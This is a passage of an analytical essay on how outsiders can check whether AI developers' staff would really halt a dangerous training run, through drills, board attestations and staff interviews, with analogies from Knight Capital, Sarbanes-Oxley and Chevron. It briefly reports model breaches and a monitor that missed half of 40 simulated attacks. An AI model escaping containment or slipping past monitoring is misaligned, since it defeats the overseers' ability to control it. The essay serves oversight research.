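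OpenAI's post mentions no drills of the rule. The company runs simulated attacks on its security boundaries, as it did during the September pause, but these test whether a model can get out, not whether anyone would stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the human decision to stop in those cases. Drilling people's decisions would still be useful, because somebody could switch the automatic system off or restart the run too soon.

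Anthropic once made a more direct promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). It said it would write procedures for several kinds of incident, including pausing training when a model reached a capability threshold, and would "run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It also said it would prepare people inside the company for the possibility of such pauses.

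Anthropic did not say how often it would run the exercises, whether it would warn staff beforehand or whether it would publish the results. The same policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its main procedures. A reviewer might have confirmed that an exercise took place without judging whether the company would have paused in a real case.

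Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with what it calls a "comprehensive rewrite". Its public change log, up to May 2026, doesn't show whether the new policy still includes the promise of exercises, and it contains no results from one. An outsider can therefore give the old promise very little weight.

Anthropic has published results for the first term in the formula, the share of problems noticed. Axios reports that the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught eight in every trial, so it must have caught the other 12 in between one and nine trials each. The claim that it "caught 50%" therefore seems to count any attack that it caught at least once. A single trial would on average have caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks. The attacks were specially designed and may have been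 unusually hard to spot, and the monitoring has probably changed since Anthropic reported the test in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Still, because Anthropic published this poor result, a good result later would be easier to believe.

### A drill that outsiders could believe

If an outside body wants to test whether a developer's staff would stop its largest training run, outside assessors should write the drill's scenario, with help from one or two of the company's security engineers who will not take part. If the run's managers wrote it, they could choose a warning that their staff would easily recognise.

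Very few people should know the date of a drill. A board member authorises the programme, and the chief executive knows only that some drills will happen during the year, because his reaction may be part of the test. One controller stays on duty throughout the drill and can end it at once if a real emergency begins.

Before the drill, the assessors leave a sealed plan with someone outside the company. The plan states the correct response and what counts as a failure, so that nobody can decide afterwards that the exercise was only meant to test communications. They pick the run and the time at random from a list that includes the most expensive runs and some weekends.

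The assessors then feed false records into a copy of the monitoring data, without touching the model or the real security systems. The records might suggest that an agent has obtained a password and contacted an unfamiliar server. They should also have an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled software update, that staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the right response is to pause.

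In some drills, the alert should have an innocent explanation that is true and easy to confirm. Otherwise, a team that stopped everything would get a perfect score. Managers might tolerate constant halts briefly, but they would soon find a way to ignore the alerts.

Two other versions of the drill use a person as well as planted records. In one, a manager who knows about the drill tells the engineer that the run cannot stop before Friday, and the assessors see whether the engineer gives in. In the other, a researcher who knows about the drill calls a halt on grounds that meet the written conditions, and her manager, who doesn't know, has to decide whether to accept it. The second version comes closest to the kind of disagreement in which a halt right matters, and the researcher risks little because the assessors can explain her behaviour afterwards.

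If someone orders a stop during a drill, the training run should actually stop. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so after a halt the developer loses the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. The assessors record who noticed the warning, who called the halt, whether anyone overruled it, how long each step took and how much computing time the company lost. They should not reveal that it was a drill until the managers have upheld or reversed the halt.

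The company should publish how many drills it planned, cancelled and completed. It should also publish the results and times for each step, the size of the run and the number of unnecessary halts. The company can keep a scenario secret while it still needs it for drills. If a team fails and later passes, the company should report both results. Under a related Coast Guard rule, a repeat exercise after a failure does not count towards a unit's annual quota in the same year.

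Published drill results should also cover whether the faults found were repaired. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors oil-spill drills in Alaska, observes that many of the concerns it has noted "have remained consistent across time". When a drill finds the same fault every year, the result is mostly evidence that managers have not fixed it.

Companies will dislike publishing failures, though there is a small precedent. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques. Admitting that an engineer ignored a serious warning would be much more embarrassing. Getting such results published may require a law or an agreement with an outside assessor.

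### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose that a developer passes all ten of its drills. Its true failure rate could still be fairly high, because ten passes can happen by luck. If p is the chance of failing any one drill, and the drills are independent, the chance of passing n drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

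If a company passes all ten of its drills, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. A company with that failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing ten drills in a row. The bound falls slowly as the number of drills rises, and a single failure raises it considerably.

| Number of drills | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
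| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

To bring the bound down to 1%, a company would need 299 drills without a failure, which would take almost 25 years at one a month. Even 30 drills would take two and a half years, and by then the staff, the models and the rules would all have changed. Drills can therefore reveal an unreliable halt right fairly quickly, but they can't quickly show that one is very reliable.

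It is also hard to make the drills independent. Ten drills with the same team in the same month are closer to one drill repeated than to ten separate drills, because every result depends on whether that team has an engineer bold enough to call a halt. The assessors should spread the drills across teams, shifts and kinds of work. They should also report technical and decision drills separately, because a combined total with 29 successful tests of a switch would obscure the one drill in which an engineer kept quiet.

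### Rehearsed staff, low stakes and false alarms

All of these figures are evidence about real emergencies only if people behave the same way in drills. If they suspect a drill, they will probably stop the run because they know the examiners want them to.

Passing a drill can be much weaker evidence if staff suspect it is a drill, as some invented numbers show. Suppose, as in the table on yearly counts, that staff halt on 80% of real occasions if the right is real and 10% if it is nominal. If nobody suspects a drill, one pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises an outsider's belief that the right is real from 50% to 89%. Now suppose that people who suspect a drill halt the run 99% of the time under a real right and 95% under a nominal one. If there is an even chance that the person on duty suspects a drill, the ratio drops to 1.7 and the belief rises only to 63%. If everyone has been told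 in advance, it rises only to 51%.

Assessors can make participants less likely to suspect a drill by using realistic evidence and irregular dates. They could also ask participants afterwards whether they had guessed it was a drill, and publish the results separately for those who had not. The answers need some caution, because some people will claim they guessed to excuse a poor response, or deny it to make a good one look better. A team that has practised stopping a run may be quicker to stop one when it matters, so rehearsal can make the company safer even though it makes the test less informative.

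The low stakes of a drill are harder to deal with. An engineer who halts a run in a drill sets her colleagues back an hour or two, while a real halt might last for weeks and delay a product. It helps to hold drills on the company's most expensive runs, let the stop take effect, and not reveal that it was a drill until managers have responded. For that hour, the engineer believes she may have cost the company a great deal. Her behavior in such a drill is better evidence than her answer to a survey about what she would do.

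Drills can test whether someone stops a run and whether a manager restarts it the same afternoon. But no company will stage a fake six-week halt, so only actual pauses provide evidence on whether executives would keep the halt in place in the third week while a competitor released a new model.

Companies may object that drills are disruptive. In the Oil Spill Task Force's *2021 Drills High Level Summary Table* (2026), Alaska says it holds unannounced drills "sparingly and as the need dictates". For AI, the loss of computing time looks small. A run on 10,000 chips uses 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. Twelve drills that each stopped it for an hour would use up 120,000 chip-hours, or 0.14% of the total. If each drill lost five hours, the total would still be under 0.7%. The disruption to people may be worse, especially if the assessors page them at night, but on-call engineers already accept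 some disruption of this kind.

False alarms are the more serious objection. If a company has two real alerts of the highest class in a year and runs 12 drills, six in seven of those alerts are drills. Staff may learn to assume that any alert is a drill, much as the oil companies' response teams assumed that a call was spam. Running more drills would improve the statistics but make this problem worse.

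The company can respond by requiring staff to treat every alert as real. Someone who thinks an alert is probably a drill would still have to pause the run or fail the drill. This rule protects against the worst outcome, in which people ignore a real danger because they expect the controller to appear. But it does not restore the drill's value as evidence, because an engineer who is fairly sure that nothing is at stake needs no courage to stop the run.

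A reasonable compromise might be to run technical drills often and openly, and decision drills rarely and in secret. Testing the switch doesn't require anyone to believe in a fake emergency. Four decision drills a year would be too few for a tight statistical bound, since the failure rate could still be as high as 53% even if all four passed. But if an engineer kept quiet or a manager overruled her in two of the four, that would be enough to show outsiders that something was wrong.

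## What is a board's attestation worth?

In an attestation, a board or an executive signs a statement that some fact about the company is true. The signature identifies who must answer for the statement, whereas a developer can publish a halt policy, a count of halts or drill results without anyone in particular vouching for them. An attestation is useful only if it is specific enough to turn out false and a false one carries a penalty.

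An attestation also describes past events that a company can't change, such as how many halt requests its managers refused last year. A policy is a promise about the future, which the company can revise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Wording that could turn out to be false

A board can truthfully sign the sentence "The company maintains a process for halts" for any developer with a written procedure, including one whose staff would never dare to use it. The board is about as likely to sign whether or not staff would use the procedure (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the signature adds almost no evidence beyond the written policy.

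A stronger attestation might read as follows (the figures are invented). During the year, 30 alerts met the written conditions for a halt. Twelve staff members made 14 requests to stop work. Management granted 11, refused two and reversed one before the concern was resolved. The company did not dismiss, demote or transfer any of the twelve, but one resigned.

| Statement | What would show that it was false |
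|---|---|
| "The company maintains a process for halts" | Proof that no process exists |
| "Staff can stop work without fear" | Proof of what staff feel, which the company can always dispute |
| "Management refused two of 14 requests" | One email or witness revealing a third refusal |
| "The company demoted none of the 12 people who made requests" | One personnel record |

The statement about demotions is better than a general assurance that nobody suffered for speaking up, because managers record dismissals, transfers and pay but rarely write down that they are punishing someone. The resignation is worth including because a reader may want to know why that person left.

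Even with the strong wording, if staff are too frightened to ask for a halt, the board can truthfully attest that staff made no requests, that management refused none and that nobody was demoted for making one. Reporting the number of alerts helps expose this problem, since a reader who sees 30 alerts and no requests will want an explanation.

A penalty for lying can make an attestation stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of developers with a real halt right could sign a statement showing many requests and few refusals. Of those with a nominal right, 5% could sign it truthfully and another 10% would lie. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.15, or 4, which raises an outsider's belief that the right is real from 50% to 80%. If a heavy penalty cut the share who would lie from 10% to 2%, the same statement would raise that belief to about 90%.

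### Knight Capital and the word "processes"

American stockbrokers already have to make a similar attestation. Under a rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to the stock exchanges must have controls that limit its trading risks, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule was severely tested in 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares.

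The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened. A technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, an obsolete function on that server began sending orders to the market and kept sending them after it had filled the customers' orders. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

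The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to halt its order-routing system when the system behaved abnormally, and no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. It concluded that staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Instead of disconnecting it, they searched for the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. OpenAI's staff faced a similar uncertainty during the breach of September 2026.

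In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a document stating that the firm had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. He should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC found that the two claims are not equivalent, so Knight had separately violated the certification requirement. It also found that the drafting error was unintentional and that the chief executive, who did not notice it, believed he was certifying compliance.

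The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since July 2011, so a correctly worded certificate would have met the formal requirement but been untrue. The SEC did not accuse Knight's chief executive of lying or blame the losses on the certificate's wording. Knight agreed to the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

Before signing, the chief executive received a report on the firm's internal reviews, with supporting certifications from eight senior employees. That report contained a similar drafting error, and all eight believed that Knight was in compliance. There is no record that any of the nine signatories noticed the error or the missing controls.

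Knight's first assessment, one of the reviews behind these signatures, mostly listed the controls the firm already had and confirmed that they worked. It did not cover what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some of the review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The firm's written description of its controls was still incomplete when the chief executive signed, and someone had told him that revisions were pending.

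Knight had also received a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. A board that attested only to the number of halts could likewise confirm that staff had dealt with last year's incident without asking who would stop a different one.

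Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. That was about 2.6% of what it had lost in 45 minutes. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The order was against the company alone, so it imposed no penalty on the chief executive for the certificate he had signed. Afterwards, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note from the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were robust and whether their certifications complied.

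The case is strong evidence that wording matters legally and that an honest executive can sign a certificate without knowing whether it is true. It cannot show how often certification works, because the SEC does not issue orders about accidents that were prevented. An executive at another broker may have asked an awkward question before signing and had a fault repaired.

### Did certification make company accounts more accurate?

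The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, provides a larger sample. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must also confirm that they have evaluated the controls that bring important information to them, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

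Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied two ways companies make their profits look better. The first, choosing convenient accounting estimates, grew from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed and then declined significantly. The second is changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This practice had been declining before the Act and increased afterwards.

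Managers seem to have moved from a method that had become dangerous to one that was still legal. If an AI developer's board had to attest to the requests it refused, the developer might likewise refuse fewer and persuade more researchers to withdraw theirs. However, the study cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because the Act also created a new regulator for auditors and the scandals had caused widespread fear.

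Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) came closer to isolating the effect of certification in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. The researchers found little sign that the stock market responded to whether a company's executives had certified. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust. The study tested what investors learned from certification, and accounts could have become more accurate without share prices moving.

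The most discouraging evidence concerns internal controls, which resemble halt rights more than profits do. Under another part of the Act, managers must report serious weaknesses in their controls over financial reporting. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examines companies that later had to correct their accounts because of such weaknesses. Only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses at the time, and the proportion fell over the years. Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report them.

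These companies all had accounts that went wrong, so the study does not show how many companies with sound accounts reported truthfully. But these are the cases in which an outsider most needs a warning. Leading AI developers also need enormous amounts of outside capital. The research as a whole suggests that certification probably discouraged some manipulation, but that a clean statement about controls deserves only modest confidence.

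### The White House Accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. They will monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it. An independent board committee will oversee all of this and receive the reports.

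None of the four layers mentions stopping work. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) requires the committee to "ensure any issues identified are remediated". A company could remedy a problem by halting a run, or by fixing the fault while the run continued, as Knight's engineers tried to do. The four commitments also do not require the committee to publish or sign anything.

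The executives signed the Accord for their companies as a promise about future conduct, so it is not itself an attestation. It is also not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

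The Accord may still be useful, because an independent board committee that receives audit reports would be the natural body to sign an attestation about halts. The Accord has already had some effect on what companies do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its agreements with four outside evaluators support its commitments under the Accord. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could adopt common wording for reporting halts.

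State laws carry penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with it. If a framework gives staff a halt right, a developer that claims to honour it while overruling every request could be breaking the law. But SB 53 does not require a board to sign a count of requests and refusals, and a developer can avoid the risk by leaving the right out of its framework. The law also excuses statements made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

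New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports and doesn't require an attestation about halts. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

These are small sums for the companies concerned. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The embarrassment of losing such a case would probably deter executives more than the fine.

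Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its framework can test a halt right only if the framework contains one. If the developer has promised only to maintain a process, the auditor may confirm that it exists and report full compliance. California's registry of auditors addresses a separate problem, their standing. A reputable auditor makes an attestation more believable, but readers still learn little from it if it is vague.

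### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

One board committee already has the formal power to stop a release. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a for-profit company controlled by its nonprofit foundation, and made safety commitments to obtain the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

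The committee has some independence from the managers whose work it would stop. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may observe the company board's meetings. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of its shareholders. The committee's power is much closer to a halt right than a chief executive's freedom to delay a product, because the committee can act against the chief executive's wishes.

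However, the stated power covers releases, and neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the September breach involved a release. The committee's general authority to demand safeguards might extend to internal tests and training, but the undertakings do not explicitly give it the power to stop a training run.

There is no public evidence that the committee has ever blocked a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had halted or changed one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, KTVU attributed the decision to concerns among researchers and did not mention the committee, though the committee may have played a part in private.

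An attestation could settle much of this without revealing technical secrets. Each year, the committee could sign a statement of how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed or blocked, and how often management asked it to reconsider. If it blocked none, it could state how many it approved only after demanding changes. OpenAI made its undertakings to state officials who can sue it, and California has since done so over the company's safety incidents. Those officials are therefore well placed to ask for these figures.

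### What changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company must now file regular reports with the SEC, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its finance chief must certify them under Sarbanes-Oxley. Investors who lose money because of a false or misleading statement may sue. Shareholders can now use a claim about halts, which would once have been only a blog post, as evidence in a lawsuit.

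OpenAI has postponed its own listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026). The ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales, so OpenAI still cannot legally mislead its investors. But it does not have to publish certified quarterly reports, and fewer people could sue.

Investor law covers only material information, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A long delay to a new model may well qualify, because Anthropic earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Stopping a small experiment for an afternoon almost certainly would not qualify, and neither would most refused requests, at least until a disaster made one of them important. Investors are therefore most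 likely to hear about the large pauses that Anthropic would probably have announced anyway.

Fear of lawsuits can also make a company's statements vaguer. Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season*, a legal guide, warns companies about the penalties for misleading claims on climate change. It suggests they may be wise to describe their climate initiatives as aspirations rather than commitments to specific results, unless they are actively working towards those results. A lawyer could easily give an AI developer the same advice about halts, and investors would then read that the company "maintains a process". A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the claim, as the SEC did for brokers.

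According to Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that work under fewer limits. This is a fair warning to investors, but it would be equally true of a developer that halted work every month and one that never had.

The share price gives executives another reason to care how they describe a halt. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, according to the Associated Press, but their closing price of $106.45 was still below the $111.50 at which they had first traded 11 days earlier. Because the price moves this much, the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt that followed a frightening test result, had no end date and benefited a competitor.

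Anthropic would also still have to pay its suppliers during a halt. It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Six weeks' share of that $69.8 billion is roughly $8 billion. The delay would not waste all of this money, because Anthropic can use the chips for other work, but a wider halt would leave expensive machines idle. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that the listing could increase shareholder pressure for returns.

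Shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to halt or to continue. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. A statement about halts from the four directors the Trust elects would mean more than one from Amodei, who would be vouching for his own decisions.

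The same structure makes it hard for investors to demand such a statement. Shareholders of American companies can currently submit proposals for a vote, such as one asking the board to report on halts, but the SEC proposed in September to rescind the rule that governs this. A group of Delaware lawyers has drafted a replacement for companies incorporated in that state, such as Anthropic. According to the Corporation Law Council's *White Paper on Stockholder Proposals* (2026), the largest companies would have to accept up to three proposals a year. The votes would not bind the board, and Anthropic's founders could outvote everyone else.

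### Do directors only sign what managers tell them?

Directors usually work part-time and depend on managers for most of what they know. An AI developer's board would probably learn about a refused request from the executive who refused it, or from someone who reported to him. Knight's chief executive worked full-time, received assurances from eight senior people and still didn't know that the company's controls were inadequate. An outside director who reads a summary once a quarter is likely to know less.

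Supporters of attestations reply that liability gives directors a reason to ask questions. Directors can already face such liability in Delaware. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and a shareholder sued the directors. The state's Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019 because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. An AI developer's directors could face a similar claim if they never asked about halts.

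But this duty is fairly easy to satisfy. Directors must make an honest effort to set up a reporting system and must not ignore serious warnings, but courts will not normally hold them liable just because the system missed something. Liability can even discourage directors from asking questions. If the law punishes only signatories who knew a statement was false, a director who suspects that managers have been refusing requests is safer not finding out.

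The wording of the attestation can remove some of this advantage. Signatories could state how they checked the figures as well as the figures themselves, as executives do to some extent under Sarbanes-Oxley. The board committee might attest that its members spoke privately to everyone whose request management had refused, and that an auditor compared a random sample of alerts with the register. A director who had skipped the interviews could not sign that statement in good faith, however little she knew about the requests. If management refused two or three requests a year, the interviews would take an afternoon.

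This only partly answers the objection. A researcher may not trust a director enough to speak frankly, and managers may know of requests that nobody wrote down. The objection should be strongest when an attestation rests on managers' summaries and no outsider can inspect the records, because the directors then risk little by believing what they are told. Directors take a much greater risk in signing a false statement when an auditor has access to the alerts and staff can contradict the board in public.

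## What can current and former staff reveal?

Staff know about halts they wanted but never requested, which leave no trace in a register or computer log. They may also know that a figure their board has signed is wrong. Outsiders can learn much more by asking staff about past events than by asking whether they would halt a dangerous run, because people are poor at predicting how they will behave when somebody senior wants the opposite.

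### What people predict and what they do

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling published an experiment on whether nurses would obey a dangerous order. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty. Posing as a doctor they had never met, he told each to give a patient 20 mg of the drug Astroten. The label set a daily maximum of 10 mg, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the overdose. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

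The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses elsewhere and asked what they would do, and 31 said they would refuse. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since 21 of the 33 were students and nobody was hurrying them on the telephone. But an AI developer's staff survey also lacks that pressure, because the people filling it in are not facing an impatient manager.

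Obedience also depends heavily on the circumstances. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, only two of 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Their caller used the name of a real doctor, the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, and they could consult colleagues. Because all three conditions changed at once, nobody can tell which mattered. In a simulated emergency in 2020, 24 of 48 hospital teams followed a senior doctor's incorrect drug order. So the 95% from Hofling's study is not a general rate of obedience, and an outsider shouldn't assume it applies to AI engineers.

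Hofling's follow-up interviews are at least as useful as his headline figure. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, while the rest had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. In the earlier breakdown of the use rate, the first group failed at noticing the problem and the second at invoking their right to refuse. An engineer makes the second group's mistake if they see an odd log and assume that a senior researcher has already considered it.

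In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), an experimenter asked students to write a message encouraging others to join a distressing study of sensory deprivation, without mentioning the risks. The students could write it, refuse, or report him to a research committee. Of the 149 students left after the researchers excluded 11 who had been suspicious about the study, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him. A separate group of 138 people predicted their own behaviour, and only 4% thought they would comply.

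The study found no significant differences in personality or background between those who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported. A developer therefore can't reassure outsiders much by saying it hires principled people.

If nearly everybody predicts that they would do the right thing, the prediction barely distinguishes one company from another. Suppose that 96% of staff say they would halt a dangerous run at a company where the halt right is real, and 90% say so at a company where it is nominal. One employee's yes has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which raises an outsider's belief that the halt right is real from 50% to about 52%. Hundreds of such answers would not help much more, since staff at both kinds of company are overconfident for the same reason.

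Surveys that ask staff whether they feel free to halt a run have a different problem, which is that a training course could improve the results without making anyone more likely to stop one. In an experiment reported in *Giving people the words to say no*, researchers told one group that they had a right to refuse a request and taught another group how to refuse it. The second group felt significantly freer to say no, but 70% of them still complied, compared with 80% of the first group. With 174 participants, that difference could easily have been due to chance.

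Hypothetical questions are better for comparing situations than for predicting how often people will speak up. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, a study of cancer doctors and nurses, the share who said they would speak up ranged from 45% to 96%, depending on the error and the scenario's details. They were least likely to mention a colleague's failure to disinfect his hands. Discomfort predicted silence almost as strongly as potential harm predicted speaking up, and junior staff felt more discomfort. The percentages are probably too high, but the gaps between them may still show where speaking up is hardest. An AI developer could describe the same alert to all its engineers while varying the size of the run and the seniority of its owner. A sharp drop in willingness to halt a senior executive's run would be worth knowing about even if every figure were inflated.

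### The leak at Chevron's Richmond refinery

On 6 August 2012, workers at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a pipe leaking hot, flammable oil. The refinery kept the unit running while firefighters stripped insulation from the pipe to find the source. Vapour escaped and a flash fire started, but they put it out and carried on. The pipe then ruptured. The fire that followed endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015).

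Chevron's policy gave every individual the authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it to demand a shutdown. The interviews in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) show that several people were uncomfortable with the work, and some recommended shutting the unit down, but they left the decision to the managers present. One employee said he gave his opinion and then walked away so that the head operator could decide. Another asked whether they should stop and reconsider, was told that this was an emergency, and gave up because, he said, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself." Without these interviews, investigators relying on the policy and a record of formal stops might have concluded that nobody saw the danger.

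These workers had made something close to a request without formally invoking their right. A register of only formal invocations would have missed them all, and so would an interviewer who asked "Did you use your stop-work authority?", because the truthful answer was no.

Staff at Richmond had also used the authority successfully, for example when somebody skipped a step in a procedure, worked in unsafe weather or wore the wrong protective equipment. They had trouble using it for leaks and other process hazards, especially when the remedy was to shut down a unit. An AI researcher might likewise say truthfully that her colleagues stop unsafe experiments all the time. Asking her about the most expensive thing she has seen anyone stop would reveal more.

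Chevron had some warning from its own staff surveys. In 2008, 389 operators and mechanics answered a question about stopping unsafe work. 95% said that, ideally, they would stop anyone at any time, but only 68% said this was how things actually were, and 7% said they would rarely or never stop unsafe work. Asking the same people both questions was much more informative than asking only about their intentions, because the gap suggested that something was holding staff back.

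Between 2008 and 2010, the share of operators and mechanics who thought that stopping work could get someone into trouble rose from 7% to 12%. With 389 and 365 answers, an increase that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The share of managers and engineers who would stop anyone at any time fell from 77% to 64%. The Board calls this fall statistically significant too, but only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008, against 139 in 2010. In an ordinary comparison of two samples this size, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The company also surveyed a much larger group in 2010, so the fall may simply reflect a different mix of jobs.

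Even the 68% may have been optimistic. The Board cites a 2010 survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted they could stop the work.

Chevron replied that the Board had misrepresented the refinery's safety culture. According to Insurance Journal (2015), the company agreed with several of the findings but said that several of its own surveys showed that employees and contractors felt supported. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a worker may feel supported when he refuses to climb a ladder in high wind but unsupported when he wants to shut down a crude oil unit. A company that runs its own survey can choose which results to quote, so an outsider needs to see all the questions and answers. The survey of Transocean's staff before the Deepwater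 Horizon blowout showed a similar mixture of fear and confidence.

For years before the leak, inspectors and other specialists at Chevron had also tried to get vulnerable piping fully inspected or replaced, but none of them had the authority to order it. Interviewers who asked staff about refused requests could have found this problem long before 2012, while interviewers who asked only about the day of the fire would have found just its last stage.

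### What gas workers said stopped them

Stopping work also takes practical arrangements, and courage may not help without them. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The researchers concluded that procedures, relations with other people and technical conditions influence the decision to stop, along with individual workers' willingness.

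The title quotes a complaint that an AI engineer might share. Suppose she can stop a run in 35 seconds but has no budget to investigate the fault and no other cluster to work on. She may let the run continue even though she is not afraid of anyone. A reserve of computing time might help her, but assertiveness training would not.

The later study of water crews by Havinga and colleagues supports this conclusion, since those crews' decisions to stop were mostly about how to do a job. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Andrew Rae co-wrote both. Colleagues also hear the answers in a focus group, so a worker may be happy to complain about procedures but unwilling to say that he is afraid of a supervisor. An investigator would therefore do well to hold focus groups first, to learn what kinds of obstacle exist, and then talk to people individually.

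### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that all three had played key roles in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the incident from outside.

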